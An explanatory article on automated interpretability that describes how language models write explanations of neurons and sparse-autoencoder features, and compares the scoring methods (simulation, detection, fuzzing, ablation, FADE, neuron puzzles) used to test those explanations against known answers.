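# Testing language-model explanations of neurons against known answers

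## How a language model explains a neuron, and what counts as a known answer

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in words, what the parts of another neural network respond to. It took its present form in May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Nobody knows the true function of most of those neurons, so researchers can't simply mark the explanations right or wrong. They do know the right answer for some units, usually because a person built or trained the unit to fit it. Researchers can use these units to check both the models that write explanations and the scores used to grade them.

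### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and at the end predicts the next token. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write as

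$$h = \mathrm{act}(\tilde{h} W_1)\, W_2$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the list of numbers that arrives for one token, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of learned weights, and act is a simple nonlinear function that the network applies to each number separately. The middle step, $\mathrm{act}(\tilde{h} W_1)$, gives a list that is typically four times as long as the input. Each entry in this list is a neuron. Its value on a token is its activation, and the neuron "fires" when that value is positive. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all.

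Training does not label neurons. To find out what a neuron does, a person has to look at texts on which it fires and guess what they have in common. OpenAI wanted to automate this work because a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception, and because inspection by hand is impractical for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Earlier automatic methods tested units against a fixed list of concepts. Feldhus and Kopf point out that these methods could miss anything not on the list, whereas a free-text description can name whatever the explainer finds.

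Researchers also explain a second kind of unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active parts. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, the autoencoder takes a list of activations $x$ and computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

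where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $M$ and $b$ are learned. Training makes $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$ as small as possible. The first term penalises a bad copy of $x$. The second penalises the total size of the entries in $c$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of $c$ is an SAE feature, and since it has an activation on every token, everything that works on neurons works on it too. One feature they found fires on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's expectation that an "s" would follow.

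The copy loses information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, with the rewritten ones, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. SAEs also add to the labelling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a single SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to interpret one by one.

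### From activations to a sentence to a score

In the pipeline of Bills and colleagues, GPT-2 XL is the subject model, which contains the neuron. GPT-4 is both the explainer, which writes the description, and the simulator, which tests it.

The subject model first processes many short text excerpts while a program records the neuron's activation at every token. The program ranks the excerpts by their highest activation and keeps the top few. It rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and prints each excerpt as a column of tokens with a number beside each one. The explainer receives a few worked examples for other neurons, followed by these columns. It is also told to summarize in one sentence what the neuron responds to, without listing words. Its answer completes the phrase "this neuron activates for".

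In an invented example, one of a neuron's top excerpts reads "The trial opened in 1987", with a 9 beside "1987" and zeros elsewhere, and the other excerpts are similar. The explainer might output "references to the 1980s".

The simulator then gets that phrase and some new excerpts, this time without activations. At each token, it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if it assigns a probability of 0.8 to 9 and 0.2 to 4 for the token "1984", the predicted activation is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

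Sources disagree about how many text excerpts OpenAI's method sampled and how many the explainer saw. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, of which the explainer saw the top five. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a set of class notes titled *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 examples and the top 20. OpenAI's announcement does not settle the question. The class notes may have confused the method with a similar one used by Cunningham and colleagues, who took fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, kept the 20 with the highest activations and showed GPT-4 five of those. The models' input limits also favour five. According to Lee and colleagues, listing tokens and activations in columns takes four times as many tokens as plain text. Twenty excerpts of 64 tokens would therefore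 need about 5,120 tokens, and most of the models they worked with accepted around 4,096. The number of excerpts shown is the figure that matters for judging explanations. If it is five, the explainer wrote each description after seeing five passages, all from the extreme top of the neuron's range.

The explanation also describes only the inputs that activate the neuron, not what the activation does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the explanation "full stops" fits both cases.

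### Judging the explainer and judging the score

An explanation can get a low score for different reasons, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The explainer may have missed the pattern. Cunningham and colleagues mention that language models sometimes struggle when a pattern depends on the next or previous token rather than the current one. It is also possible that the simulator failed to apply a good description, or that the neuron has no short description.

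High scores are ambiguous too. Say the invented neuron actually fires on every four-digit year, but the dates in its five top excerpts all happened to be from the 1980s. If the scoring excerpts contain a few more dates from that decade and no other years, the simulator will predict the activations almost perfectly from a wrong description, such as "years in the 1980s". Feldhus and Kopf also worry that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the description.

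Whether the explainer is good and whether the score is good are therefore separate questions. A good explainer produces descriptions that match what the neuron responds to, and a good score rises as a description gets closer to the truth. Anyone can compute a score without knowing the truth, but checking the score means comparing its ranking of descriptions with the correct ranking, which nobody has for a neuron they do not understand.

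With a known answer the check is easy to set up. Give the scorer the true description and several false ones, and see whether the true one comes out on top. If it loses, the explainer cannot be at fault, since no explainer wrote it. The same known answer serves for testing the explainer: hide it, let the explainer write its own description, and compare the two. (Somebody or something still has to decide whether "dates" is close enough to "four-digit years", so even this comparison is not free of judgment.)

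In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons as claims about which inputs activate each neuron, and tested those claims. They found the explanations far from faithful, even for the top 0.6 percent of neurons by GPT-4's own assessment.

Researchers can easily assume the score is valid without meaning to. Lee and colleagues wanted to compare prompts for the explainer with little computation, so they measured how similar the resulting explanations were to the ones OpenAI had published. They acknowledged that OpenAI's explanations are not ground truth, so they mostly used neurons with high simulation scores, taking a high score as a sign of an accurate description. This is a sensible shortcut for comparing prompts, but it cannot count as evidence that the score works, because the selection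 already relies on the score. Their paper also used neuron puzzles, where the true description does not depend on any score.

### Where known answers come from

Neuron puzzles have known answers in the most literal sense. Henk Tillman made them for the project of Bills and colleagues, based on an idea from William Saunders. Each puzzle consists of sentences with activations assigned by hand, one true explanation and several false ones. No network computed the activations, so the true explanation is true by definition. But each puzzle has a limited number of sentences, and another description may fit them equally well. Testing new sentences can't show which description is right, because the neuron has no activations outside the puzzle.

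A programmed function removes that restriction, since anyone can run it on any text. In the simplest case, the program is a rule that serves as its own description, such as "return 1 on a four-digit year and 0 on anything else". Abstract concepts are harder to program. Atkinson and Feucht describe functions that researchers built around key phrases such as "contains sarcasm". An embedding model turns both the phrase and the input text into lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning, and the function returns minus the distance between the two lists. The key phrase then counts as the known answer, but only to the extent that the embedding model's measure of closeness agrees with a reader's. For example, the model might place an essay about sarcasm close to "contains sarcasm" even if the essay itself isn't sarcastic.

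Unlike puzzles and programmed functions, class labels provide known answers for units that learned their behaviour. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. A network that learns to classify them has an output unit for each class, which training pushes towards high values on pictures of that class and low values on the rest. The name of the class serves as the known answer for the unit, but it may not describe the unit's behaviour exactly. One reason is that the labels can be ambiguous. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet classes to validate a method for rating explanations in *Beyond Top Activations*. They chose classes that seemed less ambiguous, but concede that some ambiguity remained. The other reason is that training does not guarantee that a unit responds only to its class. If most boats in the photographs are on water, the unit for "boat" may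 respond partly to water, and a strict marker would then wrongly fault an explainer for mentioning water.

People can also study a real neuron and write down what they think it responds to. Feldhus and Kopf count this among the ways of creating ground truth, and cite work in which annotators attached several concepts to a single neuron. The result may be a careful opinion, but it is still an opinion based on much the same evidence that the explainer gets. Oikarinen and colleagues observe that existing crowdsourced evaluations are noisy and typically use only the inputs with the highest activations. An annotator who sees only dates from the 1980s will make the same mistake as GPT-4, and their agreement will look like confirmation. There was also no standard collection of expert opinions as of October 2025, when Feldhus and Kopf still listed a benchmark with agreed "gold" descriptions as future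 work.

The more certain the answer, the less the unit tends to resemble the neurons that researchers want to understand. A language model could solve every puzzle and still fail to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. People's labels for GPT-2 XL describe the neurons of interest, but the labels may be wrong.

### Neurons with several triggers

Many neurons may have no short correct description, although the discussion so far has assumed that one exists. A neuron is polysemantic when it activates in several unrelated contexts. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a method for explaining such neurons, notes that they are widespread in large language models.

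The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Cunningham and colleagues write a list of activations as

$$x = \sum_j a_j g_j$$

where $g_j$ is the direction that stands for concept $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. With more concepts than that, some directions must overlap. Picture two neurons and three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron's activation is $a_1 + 0.7a_3$, so it fires for concept 1 and also for concept 3, however little the two have to do with each other. The arrangement does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

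When a neuron responds to two concepts but more strongly to the first, the explanation can miss the second. If the two concepts occur with similar strength, the first drives the neuron higher, so the top excerpts will mostly show that concept and the explainer will describe only that one. Cunningham and colleagues found a real case in a coordinate of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a model's layers pass along. Apostrophes accounted for a large share of the coordinate's highest activations but very little of its middle and lower activations.

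It is hard to say what the right answer for that coordinate would be. "Apostrophes" is accurate for its strongest activations but misleading elsewhere. A complete list of triggers could fill a paragraph, and a phrase vague enough to cover them all would predict almost nothing. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in its release and added that a neuron might represent a single concept for which people have no word. *NeuronScope* addresses the problem by sorting a neuron's activations into groups with different meanings before explaining them. Researchers also train SAEs, partly in the hope of getting features with one meaning each, but they do not always get them. Cunningham and colleagues list five sample features, and GPT-4's description of the best-scoring one names the digit 5 and then adds weaker activation for personal names and some nouns.

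Most known answers contain only one pattern by design. A puzzle has one true explanation, a function has one key phrase, and an output unit has one class. Success on them shows that an explainer can find a single pattern, which is easier than describing a neuron that responds to four. A builder can deliberately give a unit two unrelated triggers, but whoever marks the explanation must then decide how much credit to give for finding only one.

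## How explanations are scored when the answer is unknown

Without a true description for comparison, researchers test whether they can use an explanation to predict which texts activate the neuron. If a neuron responds to four-digit years, texts with such years should activate it and other texts should not. A July 2024 post by EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools for this work, describes two ways an explanation can fail. Its example is an SAE feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers "bus stop", while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't stop".

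Two fractions measure these errors:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that match and activate}}{\text{texts that match}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that match and activate}}{\text{texts that activate}}$$

The broad explanation has perfect recall but poor precision, while the narrow one has perfect precision but poorer recall. Huang and colleagues also require both precision and recall in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, where a neuron must activate on "all and only" the strings that refer to the concept. Most of the scores below combine the two, and the weight of each depends on the test texts as much as on the formula.

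### The simulation score

The simulation score is a Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula that OpenAI's released code uses. It pools the tokens of all the excerpts into one long list:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

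Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted one, and a bar marks the mean over the whole list. The score runs from −1 to 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

Suppose six tokens have real activations (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 2) and predicted activations (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0). Both lists have a mean of about 1.67. The numerator of the correlation is 80 − 16.7 = 63.3, and the two sums of squares are 68 − 16.7 = 51.3 and 100 − 16.7 = 83.3. The correlation is 63.3 / √(51.3 × 83.3), or about 0.97.

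If the simulator had predicted 5 instead of 10, the score would still be 0.97. Multiplying every prediction by a positive number α multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by α, so α cancels. Adding a constant to every prediction makes no difference either, because the mean moves by the same amount. So the predictions have to match the pattern of the neuron's activations but don't have to be in the same units. As Chen points out, calibrating the predictions to the real activations, as OpenAI does, can't change the score as long as the fitted line slopes upwards.

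Strong activations affect the score far more than weak ones. Suppose the 8 and the 2 in the example come from two unrelated triggers. An explanation that names only the stronger trigger scores 0.97, as above. One that names only the weaker trigger leads to the predictions (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10) and scores 0.05. If an explanation names both and the simulator predicts 10 for each, it scores 0.81. This complete explanation scores lower than the one that names only the stronger trigger because it doesn't specify that one trigger is four times as strong as the other.

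When an explanation scores at least 0.8, Bills and colleagues conclude that it captures most of what the neuron does on its top-activating text, as measured by GPT-4's simulation. The same explanation can get a very different score on text other than the neuron's top-activating examples.

### Random text and top-activating text

Excerpts picked at random show how a neuron behaves in ordinary text, but most neurons rarely fire. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and on only about 0.01 percent of tokens. If its activations were independent of one another, about 94 percent of samples of ten random 64-token excerpts (640 tokens in total) would contain none. The correlation would then be undefined, because its denominator would be zero. A yes-or-no test would still produce a score, but a useless one,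 because "does not fire" would be the right answer every time, even for an explanation that mentioned Socrates and missed Los Angeles.

Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, which researchers call top-and-random scoring. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for the mixture. A neuron with several meanings may have no simple explanation across ordinary text, but the excerpts that activate it most strongly let researchers test the method as though that problem had been solved.

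A 2023 post, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, shows how scoring top-activating and random excerpts together can mislead. It used five excerpts of each kind and computed the correlation over each group and over all ten. SAE features from the residual stream of Pythia-70M scored higher than the stream's ordinary coordinates on each group separately, but no higher on all ten together.

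The reason is that some coordinates stay high throughout a passage. Several were high throughout texts that were mostly numbers, and GPT-4's explanation, "numeric values, sequences, and lists", was enough to distinguish those excerpts from random ones. It did not indicate which tokens within an excerpt had the higher activations.

A small example makes the size of the effect clear. Let a top excerpt have activations (6, 8, 6, 8) and a random one (0, 0, 0, 0). A simulator that predicts 5 for every token of the first and 0 for every token of the second gets a correlation of 0.98, although it has no idea which tokens matter. Chen separates the two sources of the score with the identity

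$$r = \sqrt{B\hat B}\; r_b + \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\; r_w$$

where $r_w$ is the correlation of the deviations from each excerpt's own mean, and $r_b$ is the correlation of the excerpt means. The share of the real activations' variance that lies between excerpts is $B$, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. In the small example $\hat B$ is 1, so the term with $r_w$ vanishes and the whole 0.98 comes from telling the excerpts apart. A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation picks out the right tokens should look at $r_w$, or at least at the scores for top and random text separately.

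### Why simulation favours recall

EleutherAI says simulation is biased towards recall, because a simulator given the broad explanation could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) also write in *FADE* that simulation tends to favour broad, high-level explanations.

The correlation formula itself has no such preference. For a unit that is either on or off, and rarely on, the correlation is close to

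$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

with precision and recall counted over tokens. The formula treats the two alike, so the bias has to come from the text.

Suppose the "stop" feature always fires at the same strength, and the test has five top excerpts and five random ones, each of 64 tokens. Three of the top excerpts contain "don't stop", two contain "won't stop", and the random ones don't contain "stop". The broad explanation scores a perfect 1, because every "stop" in the test activates the feature. The narrow explanation misses two of the five and scores 0.77. Now suppose that in ordinary text only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't". Over a very large sample, the broad explanation's precision is 0.1 and its correlation is about 0.32. The narrow explanation's correlation stays near 0.77, so the small test ranks the two explanations in the wrong order.

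A larger random sample would eventually correct this, but for rare features it would have to be enormous. Adding hard negatives, such as sentences about bus stops, is more efficient, but a person or a program has to find them.

### Detection and fuzzing

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI argue that an explanation should work as a yes-or-no classifier for whether a feature is active. An SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active. They propose several scores based on this idea, and detection and fuzzing are the most widely used.

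In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and a few whole texts, and answers 1 for each text that should activate the unit and 0 for each that should not. It doesn't have to find the token responsible. In the version EleutherAI first described, a program picks five activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, fifty in all, and adds twenty random texts that do not activate it. The scorer sees them five at a time in mixed order.

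With fifty positives and twenty negatives, a scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of text:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{activating}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{not activating}]\big)$$

A scorer that always answers "yes" now gets 0.5. A scorer that accepts 45 of the 50 activating texts and rejects 14 of the 20 others gets (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8.

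Other projects report the area under the curve (AUC), which can make use of the scorer's confidence. AUC is the probability that a random activating text gets a higher confidence than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half. If two activating texts get 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-activating texts get 0.7 and 0.1, the activating text gets the higher confidence in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. When the scorer gives only yes-or-no answers, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

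Two detection scores may still measure different things. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines detection with top-activating texts as the positives, whereas EleutherAI samples from the whole activation range. The difference matters for narrow explanations. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer given a feature's strongest examples wrote about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Given examples from the whole range, it wrote a broader explanation that included "buff" and "Buffy". On a test covering the whole range, the first explanation had a detection accuracy of 0.74 and the second 0.93.

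Fuzzing works at the level of tokens. A program puts marks around some tokens in each text, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In EleutherAI's first version, all seventy texts activated the feature. Fifty had marks on the tokens that did so, and twenty had the same typical number of marks on tokens chosen at random from the rest. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations and their scores, instead places the wrong marks on texts where the feature does not fire at all. (Chen found that the marks on Neuronpedia's items often give away the answer by themselves.)

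An explanation can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, or the reverse. One feature in the study by Paulo and colleagues fires on "is" in certain formal sentences, and its explanation describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could identify a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, because almost any text contains such a verb and the explanation gives little indication of which texts activate the feature. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to predict which parts of an address would activate the feature, while the fuzzing scorer only had to check whether the marks were on an address.

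Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. The difference fits the design of the tests, because fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens. The higher correlation does not mean that fuzzing is more accurate than detection.

Detection and fuzzing also test precision poorly, as simulation does. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of it, since random text seldom contains the word that a broad explanation wrongly covers. The group tried using texts that activate a neighbouring feature (one with a similar direction in the SAE), but had not properly accounted for features that fire together. It also found that the fuzzing scorer was very poor at rejecting wrongly marked texts, and suspected the task was too hard for the model. A low fuzzing score may therefore reflect the scorer's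 limits rather than a bad explanation.

Yes-or-no tests also ignore how strong the activation is. Zhang and Wang make a similar objection to OpenAI's 0-to-10 scale. If one activation reaches 100 and the rest lie between 2 and 9, rounding leaves nearly all of them at 0 or 1. Their alternative, DAME, sorts texts into low, medium and high activation by their rank for the feature being explained. The scorer then receives one text from each group and puts the three in order of activation. The score is the share of trials in which the order is exactly right, and random guessing would score one in six.

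Paulo and colleagues proposed two further classifiers that work without asking a model for a verdict. Surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict a text, compared with the filler description "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should help more on activating texts. Embedding scoring turns the explanation and each text into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The score for both methods is the AUC. Embedding scoring works better for explanations about topics than for those about small words. For example, an explanation about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, where the simulator correctly picked out "plus", but 0.43 on embedding.

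### What the scores cost

The case for detection and fuzzing rests largely on price. A simulator has to produce a prediction for every token, and its prompt needs long worked examples with a number beside each token. A detection scorer needs shorter examples and returns one digit per text. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
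|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation gets every prediction from a single pass through the model. It requires the probabilities the model assigns to tokens in its prompt. Providers of the leading closed models did not make these available, so researchers who used those models had to pay for the token-by-token form. Embedding scoring cost about $50, less than anything in the table.

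These costs depend heavily on the number of test texts. In an earlier post, EleutherAI estimated that token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $96,000 per million features, about a twentieth of the rate in the table, because it counted five texts per feature instead of 100. Cheaper scoring lets researchers use more texts and cover more of the activation range, but more texts alone don't make the score stable. Van der Ben and colleagues found that all the scores they tested could change considerably with the sample or the corpus.

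### Scoring with generated inputs

A language model can also write new texts to fit the explanation, and researchers can run the neuron on them. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC (Summarize and Score) that does this for any function $f$ from text to a number. Its score is

$$\frac{\text{mean of } f(\text{Text}^+) - \text{mean of } f(\text{Text}^-)}{\sigma_f}$$

where Text⁺ stands for the generated texts, Text⁻ for unrelated texts and $\sigma_f$ for the standard deviation of $f$. A score of 1 means that the generated texts raised the activation by one standard deviation. In practice the unrelated texts come from a large general corpus.

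EleutherAI's version has the model write ten texts based on an explanation and counts how many activate the feature. The group tested 300 explanations of GPT-2 features and found that a significant fraction failed to produce texts that activated the feature. It suggested that the model may have written poor examples or that the explanations may have left out context the feature requires. An explanation that leaves out this context is too broad, and testing it on random texts that don't activate the feature would probably not have revealed the problem.

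MAIA, a system that explains neurons in image models by running its own experiments, has a more elaborate test. For each of three competing explanations, a GPT-4 instance writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. For each explanation, a different instance then selects from all 42 prompts the seven that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least. An image generator makes the pictures, and the researchers compare the neuron's mean activation on the two groups. Because all three explanations share one pool of prompts, an explanation gains little from having better prompts written for it.

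Generated inputs test precision directly, because every text is supposed to match the explanation, but they barely test recall. For the "stop" feature, a model given the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" would write ten texts that all activate the feature, and the test would miss that "won't stop" activates it too. An explanation that names only one of a neuron's four unrelated triggers can get full marks. The generator's habits also limit the test, because it might write "don't stop" every time even when given a broader explanation.

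### Ablation and intervention scores

All the scores so far stop at the activation. Bills and colleagues also defined an ablation score, which measures whether the simulated activations could stand in for the real ones inside the network. Atkinson and Feucht give it as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

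The subject model first processes a text $x$ normally, which gives $m(x)$, its predictions for the next token at each position. It processes the text again with the neuron $n$ fixed at the simulated activations $s(x)$, and once more with $n$ fixed at $\mu$, its mean activation over all tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. AvgJSD averages it over the positions in the text, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over texts.

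If the mean activation shifts the model's predictions by 0.020 and the simulated activations shift them by 0.005, the score is 1 − 0.005/0.020 = 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1. A simulation that shifts the predictions as much as the mean does scores 0, and one that shifts them more gets a negative score.

Unlike the correlation, this score depends on the neuron's units. A simulator that predicts exactly half of every activation has a perfect correlation but feeds the network the wrong values. Errors also count in proportion to their effect on the output, so missing an activation that has no effect does not lower the score. The measure takes a lot of compute because it needs the full simulation and further runs of the subject model. Bills and colleagues judged the correlation a reasonable stand-in and mostly used that instead. An explanation with a high ablation score may still mention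 only inputs, without describing what the neuron does to the output.

Intervention scoring is meant for explanations that do describe the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. To test an explanation $z$ of this kind, they have the subject model continue some prompts twice, once normally and once while they alter the feature. A scorer then estimates how probable $z$ is, given each continuation:

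$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

A strong enough intervention could make the model repeat one word forever, an effect that would be very easy to describe. Scores are therefore compared only between interventions that shift the model's predictions by the same amount.

### The four measures of FADE

Puri and colleagues designed FADE (Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation) to measure these different kinds of success separately. It gives each explanation four scores, called clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness.

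Clarity uses generated texts. If $A_c$ is the set of activations on texts that a model wrote to fit the explanation, and $A_n$ is the set on random natural texts, then

$$\text{clarity} = \left|\, 2 \cdot \frac{\text{number of pairs with } a_c > a_n}{|A_c|\,|A_n|} - 1 \,\right|$$

The fraction is the AUC, and the rest of the formula rescales it so that chance is 0 and perfect separation is 1. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a neuron whose activation reliably falls when the concept appears also gets a high score.

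Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts, including some that activate the unit most strongly and some that activate it less. A language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and FADE discards the texts rated 1. The 1s are also the least reliable ratings. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o for 93 percent of the texts GPT-4o rated 0 and 79 percent of those it rated 2, but only 45 percent of those it rated 1.

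Purity uses the same ratings but asks more of the very highest activations. It is the average precision,

$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall from treating every text above the $j$-th activation threshold as a match. To see how it differs from responsiveness, suppose 1,000 texts include ten that express the concept. In order of activation, ten unrelated texts come first, then the ten that fit, then everything else. Each fitting text beats 980 of the 990 others, so responsiveness is 0.98. Purity is only 0.33, because the unit's strongest activations all belong to something else.

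FADE reverses EleutherAI's meaning of "precision". EleutherAI treats the explanation as the classifier, so precision is the share of matching texts that activate the unit. In FADE the unit is the classifier, and precision is the share of activating texts that match the explanation. Low purity is therefore closer to what EleutherAI would call low recall, and it is typical of a neuron with several triggers when the explanation names only one. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-text explanations with a structured pattern language, also uses FADE's measures.

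Faithfulness tests the effect on the output. The researchers multiply the unit's activation by a range of factors while the subject model writes, and a language model judges how often the concept appears. With $R_0$ for the share of continuations that express the concept when the unit is at zero, and $R_{\max}$ for the largest share at any factor,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

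If the concept appears in 5 percent of continuations with the unit at zero and in 24 percent at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.19/0.95 = 0.2. The measure misses units that suppress a concept, and it doesn't account for whether the altered text still makes sense.

The same explanation can score high on some of the four measures and low on others. For example, one SAE feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". The explanation scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because a model told to write about belts seldom uses the idiom.

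These scores also differ from simulation scores. Puri and colleagues evaluated explanations of Llama-3.1-8B neurons from an earlier project, which had trained its explainer on descriptions that did well on a simulation-based score. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores did only slightly better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Purity depends on another language model's ratings, so it can't establish which score is right about any given neuron. But this result would be expected if simulation misses additional triggers.

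No method of writing explanations scored best on all four measures. For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, explanations based on the texts that most activate a feature averaged 0.57 for clarity and 0.21 for faithfulness. Explanations based on the output tokens that a feature promotes averaged 0.38 for clarity and 0.29 for faithfulness. A researcher who wants to steer the model might reasonably choose the second method despite its lower clarity.

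## The neuron puzzles: hand-written cases with a known answer

Bills and colleagues made 19 neuron puzzles, which other researchers have since used to compare prompts and to give explainers examples of good explanations.

### What a puzzle contains

OpenAI's code stores each sentence of a puzzle as a list of tokens. The writer puts a number beside any token on which the invented neuron fires. Tokens without a number count as zero. An invented sentence in this format might look like this:

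`["They", " will", " not", [" stop", 10], " singing"]`

The neuron has an activation of 10 on "stop" and 0 on everything else. OpenAI's program converts these lists into the same kind of record it uses for real neurons, so the explainer and the simulator can work on a puzzle without changes.

Researchers can grade an explainer's answer against the true explanation, or check that a score ranks the true explanation above the false ones. If a puzzle has three false explanations, a score that ranks them all at random will put the true one first a quarter of the time. A success also means less when the false explanations are easy to rule out. For the sentence above, any reasonable score should rank "words about cooking" below the true explanation, but "words for stopping" is much harder to rule out.

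Nineteen puzzles are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a score ranked the true explanation first in 15 of them, its success rate would be 79 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 57 to 91 percent.

Rajan Troll provided a human baseline for the puzzles. It isn't clear how well he did, or how GPT-4 did in OpenAI's own puzzle experiments. Lee and colleagues used the same 19 puzzles later in 2023 but quote neither result, so they give no human score for comparison.

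### Three puzzles and five prompts

Lee and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's prompt made the explainer's job harder than it had to be. Its columns of tokens and numbers break up the text, which makes it hard to read. They tried four alternatives, which all treat a token as strongly activating if it is in the top tenth of activations. For the invented sentence above, the five formats would look roughly like this:

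- Original: five lines, each with one token and its activation.
- Summary: the plain sentence, followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens, here just "stop".
- Highlight: "They will not [stop] singing", with no list.
- Highlight Summary: the brackets and the list.
- Highlight Summary with values: the same, but with the activation beside each listed token.

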